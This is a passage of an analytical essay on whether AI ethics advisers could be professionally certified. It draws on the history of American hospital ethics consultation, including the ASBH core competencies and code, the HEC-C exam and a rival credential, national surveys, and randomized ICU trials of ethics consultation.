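One defence of paid ethics advice is that nobody is impartial anyway. According to Hills (2013), in *Corruption in a Bioethics Free-For-All*, Rob MacDougall compared bioethicists who work for companies to public interest lawyers, and argued that the field can't hold its members to a judge's standards while it still disputes what their role is. Elliott (2013), in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, answers that conflict-of-interest rules exist to stop money from compromising people's duties, not to make people perfectly impartial. He compares MacDougall's position to giving up showers because nobody is ever perfectly clean. MacDougall has a point about advice that stays private, because a consultant who openly works for a client, as a lawyer does, misleads no one. But the client misleads the public if it presents that advice as an independent judgement.

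Rasmussen thinks outright fraud is unlikely, because an ethicist's approval isn't worth enough to a drug company to justify the risk of getting caught. She adds that patients have other protection, mainly from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve a drug before it goes on sale. Most AI products don't need such approval, so a bad ethics opinion on one could do more damage. Her argument about fraud doesn't address cherry picking, which she calls the more insidious problem.

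Supporters of a profession can reply that it would bring a code of conduct as well as a test. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* argues that a code for bioethicists is possible and should include strict rules on funding and conflicts of interest. In the chatbot case, a rule might bar the ethicist from letting the company advertise her review unless she could publish the question, the fee and her main findings. The company then couldn't advertise the review while keeping those details secret. But it could still pick a sympathetic adviser, and the body enforcing the rule would still be selling courses to the company.

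In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that technology companies practise ethics-washing, but thinks the critics' backlash has produced "ethics bashing", which reduces moral philosophy to ethics boards and voluntary schemes. She attributes this to three misunderstandings of ethics, as a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour, as a rival to political representation and organizing, or as ivory-tower theorizing about practical problems. She sees moral philosophy as a way to ask what a society should do, including whether a company should regulate itself at all.

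This is a good defence of ethics, but it gives little support to paid advice, because people can do moral philosophy without a client. It does count against critics who want law in place of ethics. Before a parliament can ban a use of AI, somebody has to argue about which uses deserve a ban, and Metzinger was doing moral philosophy when he drew up his red lines.

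## The case that ethical judgment cannot be certified

Examiners could have tested Thomas Metzinger's knowledge of moral philosophy before he drew up his red lines for AI, but they couldn't have certified that he drew them in the right places. A law examiner who marks an answer wrong can point to a statute or a court ruling, but an ethics examiner often has nothing comparable. Suppose a question asks whether a company should sell software that predicts which employees are about to resign. Candidates can fairly lose marks for not knowing the law on workplace data, or for forgetting the people the software flags by mistake. If two candidates consider all this and reach opposite conclusions, the examiner can fail one of them only by taking a side. Sceptics about certification say no professional body has the authority to take a side in a society whose members disagree about morality.

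### Whether anyone is a moral expert

For part of the twentieth century, most leading moral philosophers thought it was a mistake to look to moral philosophy for guidance. C. D. Broad, for example, held that telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's professional business (quoted in Singer, 2024). Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher known for his work on the treatment of animals, challenged that view in his article *Moral experts* (1972).

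His argument, which also appears in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, is fairly modest. To settle a moral question, a person has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias, such as a meat-eater's wish to keep eating meat. People who know moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time should reach sound conclusions more often than people with neither advantage.

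Ethics advisers would only need to be right more often than other people to count as a profession, since doctors make mistakes too. But to count how often an adviser was right, somebody would already have to know the right answers. An exam can test familiarity with concepts and arguments, but not whether the adviser will have enough time and information, which depends largely on the client.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several of the usual grounds for scepticism about moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree so much and that nobody can clearly identify the experts. Experts may well exist even if nobody can identify them, but a certificate is supposed to identify them. Archard argues instead that modern moral theories rest on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by.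 Philosophers may be the only people who can develop these precepts fully, but he thinks they shouldn't want others to defer to them, for reasons of personal autonomy and democracy.

Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common sense. One objection to that argument is that people who share the same precepts can still differ in how well they apply them, much as fluent speakers differ in how well they write. The argument from democracy is also somewhat weaker inside a company, because declining to defer to an ethics adviser leaves the decision with managers rather than voters, and the people who will live with the product have no more say than before.

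### One certificate for several jobs

H. Tristram Engelhardt, who taught philosophy and medicine, objected to what a certificate would cover. He argued in *Credentialing Strategically Ambiguous and Heterogeneous Social Skills* (2009) that hospital ethics consultants mostly do three jobs under one name. They stand in for health care lawyers, at lower cost and generally with less expertise, mediate when doctors, nurses and families quarrel, and explain which values are at stake in a dispute. They rarely tell anyone what is morally right. Hospitals value them partly for managing risk, because hiring them can help show due diligence and may settle disputes that would otherwise end in court.

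Engelhardt feared that certifying this mixture as "ethics" would mislead patients, who might expect moral guidance and get mediation. He thought consultants had reason to allow the confusion, since a certificate would raise their status and protect them from competitors. He offered no data on what patients believed. He pointed out that nobody had hard evidence of serious harm from uncertified consultants, though there was no evidence of harm from certified ones either.

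Engelhardt's deeper objection was that secular argument can't establish which morality a consultant should apply. Followers of Kant hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, while utilitarians judge acts by their results, and each side starts from premises the other rejects. Engelhardt thought agreement among experts doesn't help, because ethics commissions reach consensus when whoever appoints them picks members who already agree on enough, which makes the consensus a political settlement in moral language.

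This argument goes too far if it means that advisers can know nothing about right and wrong. A Kantian and a utilitarian would both condemn a company that hid a lethal fault in its product. But a company hardly needs an ethicist to tell it that, and is more likely to want advice on questions that divide reasonable people. Engelhardt's point about mixed skills applies to AI, where one adviser may explain privacy law, interpret error rates, train staff and calm an argument between engineers and lawyers. A certificate could cover all of these skills and still reveal little about the holder's moral judgement, which the public may think it certifies.

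### Standards without an agreed purpose

In the same year, *Of Goals and Goods and Floundering About*, by Bishop, Fanning and Bliton, raised a different problem, that hospital ethicists haven't settled what their work is for. A hospital may want shorter stays, lower costs and less frustrated staff. Bishop and colleagues call these goals, and contrast them with goods such as listening to a patient and bearing witness to what she is going through. The two can conflict, for example when a patient wants something that keeps her in hospital longer. A standard that measures the goals settles such conflicts in the hospital's favour without anyone having argued for that outcome.

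Brummett and Muaygil (2021), in *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics*, summarize the rest of the case before arguing against it. Bishop and colleagues worry that a consultant with a standard procedure will stop noticing what is unusual about a patient. Bishop's example is a consultation that began midway through a case. The ethicist went straight to the family, mostly listened, and made no clear recommendation, and some reviewers doubted that this was an ethics consultation. Bishop and colleagues also argue that quality checks ethicists design for themselves are circular, in that "the instrument assures the expert that he is in fact expert". In the abstract of a 2010 essay on PhilArchive, they warn that efforts to define the role may reduce it to "sites of power and payment".

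Brummett and Muaygil reply that these are false dichotomies. A consultant can follow a procedure and still pay attention to the particular patient, or count her cases and still listen. They describe services in Illinois, New York and California that collect figures without neglecting the human side, though this is mostly their own impression of colleagues. They say the certification exam is multiple-choice because of its budget, and that ethicists already regard it as a test of minimum knowledge. They also point out that Bishop and colleagues describe a fairly detailed procedure themselves, in which the ethicist must explore the doctors' values, check that the family understands the medicine, and know the law.

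Their main example of what happens without standards is Saudi Arabia, where one of them works as a consultant. People there widely accept that a woman needs her husband's consent for a hysterectomy, even for medical reasons. Ethicists have continued to support the rule even after a royal decree loosened male guardianship in 2019. National guidelines also let doctors issue do-not-resuscitate orders without the consent of the patient or family. In one intensive care unit, families were not involved in 53.8% of such orders, while in another study almost 70% of patients wanted a part in these decisions.

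The example is good evidence that unreflective ethics advice can do harm, but weaker evidence for certification, because official health bodies wrote the guidelines and the ethicists, by Brummett and Muaygil's own account, had become little more than tools for enforcing hospital policy. Certified ethicists might have recognized the problem, but they would still have needed the power to object. Engelhardt would also ask why an American standard should apply in Riyadh. Brummett and Muaygil say it would need adapting, and the best support for their position is the survey of what Saudi patients want.

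### Helping other people decide

American hospital ethicists responded to these doubts largely by no longer claiming to know the right answer. According to *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, scepticism about ethics expertise and respect for differing moral views led several authors to favour facilitation and mediation. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) made facilitation the standard approach. In this approach, the consultant clarifies the question, sets out the permissible options and runs a fair discussion, but usually leaves the choice to the people involved.

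The review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* gives the example of a dying patient who wants doctors to withdraw treatment but agrees to wait after her family presses her to continue. The consultant may explain to the family why her wishes matter, but shouldn't push her towards either option. If a proposed plan is unethical, the consultant should advise against it. If people can't agree, the consultant asks who has the authority to decide. In this case, the patient does.

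Facilitation is easier to certify than moral judgement. An observer can check whether a consultant found out who was involved, got the facts right and summarized each person's view fairly, without knowing what the patient should do. But somebody still has to say which options are permissible. Brummett and Muaygil point out that the documents behind the hospital exam are full of moral claims. One is that states should overturn laws that exempt parents from child neglect rules when they refuse medical care for a child on religious grounds. Some religious parents would object, so facilitation still depends on a disputed moral judgement about the limits of what is permissible. Hospital consultants can at least cite courts, legislatures and medical associations that have set many of those limits.

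In *Who am I to Say?*, Frush and Curlin (2026) argue that hospital ethics consultants were wrong to retreat from judgement. They think consultants can't keep their moral convictions out of their work, and should give frank recommendations along with their reasons and the arguments against. They cite Andrea Thornton's complaint that a candidate can memorize enough facts to pass the exam while lacking truthfulness. They also think a real profession needs a shared aim, and that hospital ethicists should adopt medicine's aim, the patient's health. But they write that assisted suicide appears to contravene this aim, which many patients and doctors would dispute. Frank advice reveals the consultant's values but doesn't give anyone else a reason to share them.

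### When the client is a company

Facilitation was developed for cases in which the person with the most at stake can usually speak or has someone to speak for her. Suppose the adviser on the companion chatbot for elderly people is a trained facilitator. She brings together a product manager, an engineer, a lawyer and someone from sales, and asks each what matters most. They agree to launch the chatbot with a reminder to take a break after two hours of conversation. All four had a fair hearing and accept the result, but no elderly user or relative was there.

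Asking who has the authority to decide doesn't solve this. In a hospital it is often the patient, who can refuse treatment whatever the staff agree, but in a company it is normally the managers. Elderly people can decline to buy the chatbot, but they can't object to a design choice they have never heard of. A job applicant may not even be able to avoid the software that screens applications.

Hospitals also treat people who cannot speak for themselves, such as unconscious patients without family or friends. ASBH's draft notes that law or policy sometimes requires a separate body to approve decisions for them. A full ethics committee can do this if it is diverse enough and represents the community, but it then acts as an independent decision-maker instead of giving a consultation. The AI equivalent would be a panel that included elderly people and could stop the launch. A company would have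 to give the panel that power voluntarily, or a law would have to require it.

Without such a panel, an adviser can still interview likely users, invite a charity for older people to the meeting, and record whose views are missing. An assessor could check these steps, provided the client had allowed them before the launch. Setting the limits on acceptable options is harder. On controversial hospital policies, ASBH wants consultants to put law, professional guidance and published ethics work ahead of their own values. An adviser on a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking has much less settled guidance, and so must rely more on the personal judgement that facilitation was meant to avoid.

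If the company advertises the meeting as a review by a certified ethicist, it will sound like approval, although a good facilitator may have approved nothing. Engelhardt wanted hospital consultants to change their title for much the same reason. A certificate in "ethics facilitation" would at least be harder to advertise as a moral endorsement.

### How AI differs from medicine

Frush and Curlin's proposal depends on an aim that people in medicine share. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that medicine is a poor model for AI development, for four reasons. The first is that developers share no aim with the people their systems affect and have no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put those people's interests first. AI development also lacks a long professional history, has few proven methods for turning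 principles into practice, and has few ways to hold people accountable when they ignore those principles. Mittelstadt was writing about developers, and some of his reasons apply better than others to advisers.

The argument that ethicists lack a common aim applies fully to AI ethics advisers. Their contractual duties are to the company, whose interests may conflict with those of its users. Frush and Curlin think hospital ethicists have never publicly committed to a substantive aim either, but those ethicists work alongside doctors and nurses who have a duty to the patient. The engineers and managers who work with an AI adviser usually have no comparable duty to users. A code of conduct could require advisers to put affected people first, but it would have to override the client's contract.

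The field's lack of history matters less, because the first hospital ethics consultants had no shared training either, and AI advisers can borrow from them and from auditors. Bias auditors and alignment evaluators have tests that others can repeat, but advisers on how much risk is acceptable have few proven methods.

AI ethics advisers face almost as little accountability as developers do. A doctor who harms patients can lose their licence and face a malpractice suit. AI advisers have no licence to lose, and a person harmed by a product they advised on usually has no contract with them. Hospital ethics consultants don't need a licence either, but the doctor who acts on their advice does, so at least one person involved risks their career over the result. Mittelstadt, like Strümke and colleagues, suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, which would give them a similar reason to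 take ethics advice seriously.

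## What certification did for hospital ethics consultants

American hospital ethics consultants got a certificate twenty years after their first written standards, and the people who wrote those standards didn't want one at first. Their experience should interest anyone planning a certificate for AI ethics advisers, but nobody has shown that certified consultants do better work, which is the main question.

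### The core competencies

In 1998 a task force published the first *Core Competencies*, which described what a hospital ethics consultant should know and be able to do. According to Hartman, Widdershoven and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network*, 21 scholars wrote it over two years, in six three-day meetings. They opposed certifying individuals. Anita Tarzian, who led the later revision, explained in Relias Media's *ASBH task force develops revision to the core competencies* that they worried a credential might replace the people already doing the work with someone who had a doctorate in ethics but no clinical background.

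ASBH published a second edition of its core competencies in 2011. *Updated core competencies for consults are important milestone for bioethics* describes a change of attitude from the first edition. The second edition presents expert individuals who answer to quality standards as valuable, but it doesn't endorse any particular way of checking them. A third edition was out by October 2025.

The review draft of that third edition lists knowledge, skills and personal attributes. The knowledge covers nine areas, from ethical theory and health law to the hospital's own policies and its patients' beliefs. Some skills are analytical, such as stating the ethical question clearly. Others involve running a meeting, writing up the case in the medical record, or listening well to people in distress. The attributes include courage, humility and patience.

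ASBH distinguishes a basic from an advanced level. For example, someone with basic skill in identifying options can list the acceptable ones, while someone with advanced skill can also weigh them and justify each. Everyone on a consultation team needs the basic level in every item, and for each item at least one member needs the advanced level. A consultant who works alone needs the advanced level in all of them. The draft drops an older model in which the whole ethics committee handled a case, because some hospitals had used the committee's size to make up for its members' lack of expertise.

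A team can be competent even if no member could do the job alone, so certifying individuals is as awkward in hospital ethics consultation as it is in AI assurance.

### The code of ethics

ASBH's board adopted a code of ethics for consultants in January 2014. Tarzian and Wocial (2015), in *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, describe how a committee drafted it and tested it in two open surveys. The second drew 393 responses, and at least 90% endorsed each element. The code has seven duties:

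1. Be competent.
2. Preserve integrity.
3. Manage conflicts of interest and obligation.
4. Respect privacy and maintain confidentiality.
5. Contribute to the field.
6. Communicate responsibly in public.
7. Promote just health care within consultations.

The code's duty of integrity comes closest to a rule against ethics-washing. Consultants should not give a "stamp of approval" to practices they believe violate agreed ethical standards, and they should be open about who funds their work and whom they report to. The rule on conflicts of interest became milder during drafting. Under an early draft, consultants were to avoid conflicts when possible, but under the final code they are to "manage" them through avoidance, recusal or disclosure. The committee thought that being on a hospital's payroll isn't in itself a conflict, although the code gives the example of an employee who is reluctant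 to disagree with someone powerful.

The seventh duty divided respondents most. Some couldn't support a code that included it, and others couldn't support one that left it out. The committee compromised by limiting the duty mostly to the case at hand. For example, if an administrator refuses to pay for a sign-language interpreter for a deaf patient, the consultant should object, but has no duty to campaign for interpreters at the patient's church.

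Tarzian and Wocial said the duties would be "aspirational rather than enforceable" until consultants had to pass an exam, complete accredited training or hold a licence, so the committee wrote "should" throughout instead of "must". Some breaches would be hard to prove even if the duties were enforceable. A consultant who advised on a dying patient without understanding advance directives, the documents in which people record their wishes about treatment, would probably be in breach. Proving that a consultant had lacked humility would be much harder.

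### Scoring real cases

ASBH first tried to judge individual consultants by their actual work. Under a scheme called Quality Attestation, consultants would submit a portfolio of past consultations, and those who passed would take an oral exam. Fins, Kodish and colleagues (2016), in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, report that they scored 23 portfolios, found the method feasible and got a reasonably wide spread of scores. A test needs that spread to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

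But it doesn't show that the scores were right. In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, David Magnus pointed out that the task force had trained its raters inconsistently, and thought it was perhaps a mistake to declare who had passed. People who had failed would be hard to recruit for the oral exam, and without them nobody could check whether the two stages produced the same results.

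Magnus also discussed a scoring tool from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals. Raters used it to grade the written record of a consultation on a four-point scale. Their reliability was only 43%, but it reached 74% when they had to choose between pass and fail. If these figures are rates of agreement, some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time on four grades and 50% of the time on two. The pass-or-fail version would then have brought the raters about halfway from chance to full agreement.

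Some people doubted how much a portfolio could show, even if it were scored perfectly. Magnus asked whether the documents reveal the quality of a consultation or only one aspect of it. In *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*, the VA's Kenneth Berkowitz said that you can't tell from one consultant's impressive portfolio whether the hospital's whole service meets people's needs. A commentary in Health Care Ethics USA praised the two-step model but said ethicists in Catholic health care would need a more specific version of it.

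Quality Attestation never got beyond a pilot. The commission that designed the later certificate preferred a written test to more probing methods because, with those methods, candidates don't all face the same material, raters mark inconsistently, and the assessment costs more. These are real problems for portfolios too, but Quality Attestation's portfolio review was the only ASBH scheme in which an outsider would have read what a consultant had done for a patient.

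### The HEC-C

The Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Commission, which ASBH supports, began taking applications for the HEC-C in June 2018. Its members defended their choices in *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* (Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues, 2020). Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of experience. ASBH's application form (2021) requires those hours to fall within the previous four years. A supervisor or colleague must be available to vouch for them, and the commission's staff audit a random 10% of applications.

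The commission had little evidence on which consultants do good work, so it based these thresholds on the existing workforce. In a 2016–2017 survey of that workforce, most respondents' highest degree was a bachelor's. About 75% spent a quarter of their time or less on consultation, and 58% handled ten or fewer formal cases a year. The commission therefore required no minimum number of cases and chose not to define what counts as a consultation.

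ASBH chose the topics for the exam's 110 multiple-choice questions through a role delineation study, a standard method in which practitioners identify the knowledge and skills their job requires. Consultants then rated each area for importance and frequency, and areas with higher ratings got more questions. Questions on evaluating and improving the quality of ethics work make up 13% of the exam.

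The question writers had to justify each correct answer from a standard work in the field, so candidates lose marks for departing from the literature, whatever the examiner believes. The sceptics' argument about taking sides then becomes an argument about which books to use, and some critics complained that the commission hadn't used a formal consensus process to choose them. Bioethics Today's *Credentialing Exam is A Battle for Power and Soul of Bioethics* concluded from sample questions that the exam would impose one school's way of doing consultations on everyone else.

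After each exam, a testing company looks for questions that the highest scorers tended to get wrong. Experts review each one and keep it, discard it or accept a second answer. This process is good at catching ambiguous wording, but it can't show whether high scorers are better with patients and families, because it compares exam answers only with other answers on the same exam.

Early demand was modest. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reports 225 applications and 209 people certified. These figures don't give an exact pass rate, since some of the other applicants may have been ineligible or still waiting. Ellen Fox writes in *One Letter Apart* that holders must document further practice, retake the exam or do both to keep the certificate.

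### Critics who took the exam

The best-known criticism came from supporters of certification. Claire Horner and three colleagues wrote *What the HEC-C?* (2020) after taking part in the first round with their team of ethicists. The team had taken part partly to help the field professionalize. Horner and her co-author Sophia Fantus summarized their concerns in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020). Horner thought the exam established a minimum of ethics knowledge but didn't measure communication, efficiency or empathy. Some job advertisements already required the certificate, which she thought could be dangerous. She expected hiring managers to treat it like the licensing exams for nurses and social workers, and to overlook expert consultants who had never taken the exam.

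Both also saw benefits in certification. Many ethicists hoped the certificate would convince hospital managers that the field is legitimate, and perhaps bring in money or staff. Fantus earned it in the second year of a fellowship, just before looking for work, and found that some employers expected it while others didn't much care.

Antommaria and colleagues conceded that certification doesn't guarantee expertise in any profession and isn't enough for a hiring decision, so hospitals still need interviews and references. They also promised to check the programme's marketing for exaggeration. But they defended the test's format. Medical schools use staged encounters to test clinical skills, but the rating scales for these are only of intermediate quality, and in-person testing would cost candidates substantially more. They said they would welcome a better test of communication and reasoning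 if someone could show it was valid, fair and affordable.

The two sides largely agree about what the exam measures and disagree mainly about what employers will think it measures. On that question, the critics seem to have the better case. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* tells candidates that the credential endorses their knowledge of key concepts, "affirming basic competence", and that holders demonstrate their ability to assess facts and analyse ethical questions. A busy hospital manager could easily take that to mean that somebody has watched them doing this work.

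### A nearly identical rival

In August 2026 Fox, a physician who holds the HEC-C, described a competing certificate called the HCEC-C. The American Institute of Health Care Professionals (AIHCP), a private company that sells continuing education, offers it under the title "Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant". Its initials differ from HEC-C by one letter, and its first four letters match the name of the commission behind the HEC-C. Fox compared the two certificates on seven tests she took from general standards for certification programmes.

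| Test | HEC-C | HCEC-C |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body accredits the programme | Yes | None found |
| The assessment is separate from the required education | Yes, a standardized exam with no required course | No, open-book exams within AIHCP's own courses |
| A study of the job determines the competencies | Yes | None found |
| Testing specialists developed the exam and formally set a pass mark | Yes | None found |
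| Candidates must document practice | Yes | No initial requirement |
| The public can see who governs the programme | Yes | No named board for this certificate |
| Renewal requires practice or a new assessment | Yes | No, continuing education can replace practice |

An applicant can qualify for the HCEC-C through study alone. AIHCP's *Health Care Ethics Consultant Certification* requires an education programme with at least 200 hours of lectures or study. Fox worked from public websites, so "none found" may mean only that AIHCP hasn't published the information. She also has an interest in the result, since she holds one of the two certificates and runs an ethics consulting firm. But the tests are sensible, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

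Hospitals now have to judge the certificate as well as the adviser, a problem that Groves and colleagues foresaw. No licensing board regulates who may use either set of initials. ASBH owns registered trademarks for the HEC-C and its full title, but Fox points out that trademark law can't prevent every confusing name and that lawsuits are slow and expensive. She recommends that hospitals specify which certificates they accept, as they already do for resuscitation training.

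So far, most candidates have chosen the stricter certificate, the HEC-C, without a regulator making them do so. On 2 August 2026, the HEC-C's directory listed 1,010 people, while AIHCP's, which includes only members who choose to appear, listed one. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that lax credentials always displace good ones. However, all seven tests cover how a programme is run, so a certificate could pass them all without its holders giving better advice than anyone else.

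### What hospitals did in the meantime

Fox also led the two national surveys that give the best picture of ordinary practice. In the first, her team surveyed a random sample of American general hospitals in 1999 and 2000. Tarzian and Wocial quote the main findings that about 81% of hospitals had an ethics consultation service and that about 29,000 people spent 314,000 hours a year on 36,000 consultations. That is roughly 11 hours a year per person.

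For the follow-up, the researchers drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, stratified by size. They sent 105 questions, 16 of them repeated from the first survey, to the person at each hospital likely to know most about its ethics service. *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), from the Greenwall Foundation, which funded the study, describes the results as a mixture of change and stagnation.

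Consultations had risen by 94%, to about 68,000 a year, but almost all the growth was in large hospitals. The median hospital still handled three cases a year. Practitioners' level of education hadn't changed since 2000. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics service had fallen from 28.0% to 19.1%.

These figures are weak evidence about the HEC-C, which was new and held by only a few hundred people when the results appeared. They are better evidence about the competencies and the code, which were meant to improve practice during those twenty years. The second edition of the competencies set five standards for how a service should run, including open access and evaluation. Access did improve, and every hospital in the follow-up let anyone involved in a case request a consultation. Records of consultations also became more common and more detailed, but evaluation got worse.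 There was no comparison group of hospitals that never received the standards, so nobody can tell how much the standards contributed to either trend, but publishing them wasn't enough to make hospitals evaluate their own work.

The decline in evaluation seems to conflict with the workforce survey behind the exam. About 75% of respondents said they performed all nine tasks in the area of evaluating and improving ethics work. But those tasks include reviewing policies and staff education, as well as formally evaluating the service. People who answer a professional society's survey may also be more enthusiastic than most.

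The HEC-C fits large hospitals much better than small ones. A candidate needs 400 hours in four years. The median hospital handles about 12 cases over that period, so its consultant would have to spend 33 hours on each to qualify through casework alone. Policy and quality work can also count, but the certificate still looks out of reach for many people who advise at small hospitals. Fox thinks these hospitals need a different approach from the one that academic ethicists designed for institutions like their own.

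Other countries have put more effort into supporting services than into certifying individuals. Hartman and colleagues describe a Dutch network of about 260 practitioners from 160 organizations, who work out together what good ethics support looks like. In Norway, where every health care trust must have a clinical ethics committee, the health ministry asked a centre at the University of Oslo to coordinate the committees' professional development. The centre wrote a manual for the committees and studies how well they work. A small hospital could use that kind of help even if none of its staff had taken a certification exam.

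### Uneven training

Fellowships are the main route into a career in consultation, and they vary widely. Fox and Wasserman (2024), in *Clinical Ethics Fellowship Programs in the U.S. and Canada*, surveyed all 36 programmes. Some fellows performed no consultations and others as many as 450. Pay ranged from nothing to $95,000. Larger programmes and those that didn't pay their fellows tended to admit weaker candidates and expect less of them.

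Fewer than half of clinical ethics fellowship programmes met the standards that the Association of Bioethics Program Directors recommended in 2017. Under those standards, each fellow should have an advanced degree, learn the core competencies well enough to work alone, and receive supervision and regular assessment. A fellowship should last at least 11 months full-time, and each fellow should lead at least 30 consultations. Eberl and Shaw (2025) write in *The Need for Accreditation Standards for Clinical Ethics Fellowship Programs* that most programmes fall short on length and number of cases. A council is now developing accreditation standards for these programmes. Eberl is president of the association that wrote the 2017 standards, and Shaw sits on the council.

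The HEC-C doesn't make up for this unevenness, because it requires no particular training. A graduate of the weakest fellowship can sit the same exam as a graduate of the strongest, provided both have their 400 hours. Fellowships judge some things that the exam leaves out. Nearly all of them reported to Fox and Wasserman that personal qualities such as compassion and humility were very or extremely important in choosing fellows. Eberl and Shaw agree that such qualities are indispensable, but worry that selectors may be biased unless they find a way to measure these qualities.

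### Lawsuits and discipline

American law doesn't require ethics consultants to be on a register, so nobody can strike them off one. Antommaria and colleagues stress that a certifying body has no power to decide who may practise. Even if the commission withdrew a consultant's certificate, the consultant could keep working for any hospital willing to employ them.

Patients and families can in principle sue an ethicist, but lawyers interviewed by Stacey Kusterbeck for the newsletter *Medical Ethics Advisor* said that ethicists are rarely named in malpractice suits. One of them, Edward Grant, knew of no track record of ethicists being held liable. Doctors, patients and families are free to reject an ethicist's recommendation, which makes it harder to blame the advice for any harm. A court might still blame an ethicist who never asked about a patient's wishes, or who told a family that recovery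 was hopeless without mentioning that some patients do recover.

One of the lawyers, Kristin Pierson, had defended a hospital's ethics team in such a case. The team had recommended ending life support for a pregnant 18-year-old whom doctors presumed brain dead but couldn't confirm with the usual tests because of the pregnancy. The hospital was sued over the recommendation, and the chair of the ethics committee had to explain it under oath. The court tried the ordinary malpractice claims first. The hospital and its clinicians won, so the claim about the ethics committee never went to trial.

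Professional standards may make lawsuits like this easier to bring. A patient's lawyer has to show that the defendant did less than a reasonable practitioner would have done, and the core competencies describe what a reasonable ethics consultant does. Grant sees this as a risk that ethicists should insure themselves against. The profession has no disciplinary body, so a written standard could help patients by giving them something to enforce in court, although this advantage is mostly theoretical so far.

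### What evidence would settle it

A certificate might help hospitals find consultants who are already good, or it might make consultants better by prompting them to study. Simply comparing certified with uncertified consultants wouldn't test either claim very well. Certified consultants probably have more experience and work at larger hospitals, so they might do better work even if the exam were useless. Trials of ethics consultation don't test these claims either, since they compare patients who were offered a consultation with patients who weren't.

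To find out whether certification makes consultants better at their work, researchers could recruit uncertified consultants who want the HEC-C and pay for a random half of them to prepare for and take the exam. A year later, raters who didn't know which consultants were in which half would judge everyone's work. They could score written records, but they should also watch the consultants handle the same staged case, with actors playing the family, because a well-written record can hide a badly run meeting. Shorter hospital stays would be a poor measure, for the reason Bishop and colleagues gave.

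Researchers would need more reliable scoring first. Suppose perfect raters would pass 60% of the records from uncertified consultants and 75% of those from certified ones. A study would need about 150 records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if two raters agree only 74% of the time, as with the VA's tool, and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 85% of the time. The 15-point gap would then appear as about 10 points, and the study would need roughly 340 records from each group. It would need still more if a few consultants had written many of the records.

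Testing whether the exam identifies good consultants would be cheaper, because the commission already has the scores. It could ask a sample of candidates, including some who failed, to submit recent consultations for blind review. If the reviewers rated the low scorers' work as highly as the high scorers', a hospital would have little reason to prefer applicants because they had passed.

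## Whether ethics consultation changes what hospitals do

Certifying ethics consultants can help patients only if the consultations themselves help. Researchers have tested whether they do in only a handful of trials, which randomly chose which intensive care patients received a consultation, and the results conflict.

### Three trials in intensive care

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest trial in 2003. They enrolled 551 adults in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals. Nurses identified patients whose care was already in dispute or about to be, for example because the family wanted everything done and the doctors thought further treatment was futile. A computer assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care. According to AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the trial, the consultant explained the issues in plain terms, reviewed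 the medical facts and the patient's known or likely wishes, and helped people agree or handle their disagreement.

Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent on average about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. In the consultation group 63% of patients died, against 58% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schneiderman took this as an answer to the fear that consultation is a pretext for "pulling the plug". Uday Nanavaty, a critical care doctor, was less reassured in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (2003). The trial may have been too small to show whether the gap was real. By a rough calculation from these figures, the true difference could be anywhere from three fewer deaths per hundred patients with consultation to 13 more.

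The deaths also matter for the main result, which compares only patients who died. If consultations caused some people to die early who would otherwise have gone home, their short stays would lower the average. But the consultation group had only 17 more deaths. Even if all 17 patients had died on the day they joined the trial, the average stay would have fallen from 11.6 days to about 10.5, and the actual average was 8.7. Nanavaty also pointed out that 77 patients in the usual-care group got a consultation anyway, while 67 of those assigned to be offered one never had it. Such mixing usually makes an effect look smaller, so it gives little reason to doubt the one found here.

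Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013) tested earlier intervention in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*. At a San Francisco hospital, a bioethicist joined the care of patients who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. Length of stay, treatment, costs and opinions of the care were much the same with or without the ethicist. Lack of training is an unlikely explanation, since the ethicist had a doctorate in bioethics, a clinical fellowship and three years' experience.

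The data from Andereck and colleagues are too imprecise to support their conclusion that proactive consultation is ineffective. Only 108 of their 384 patients died, and time in intensive care varies widely. Their p-value for ventilator days suggests that the true effect could be anything from about four fewer days to six more, a range that includes the 1.7-day effect found in the earlier trial.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, randomized 62 patients in Taipei after a doctor or nurse had asked for a consultation. The median hospital stay was 25 days in the consultation group and 70 days in the other. The medians were 7 and 21 days when counted from the start of the conflict. Most of the gap therefore seems to have opened before the conflict, when a consultation could not have affected it. Such a large early difference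 suggests that the two groups weren't alike.

| | Seven US hospitals | San Francisco | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 551 | 384 | 62 |
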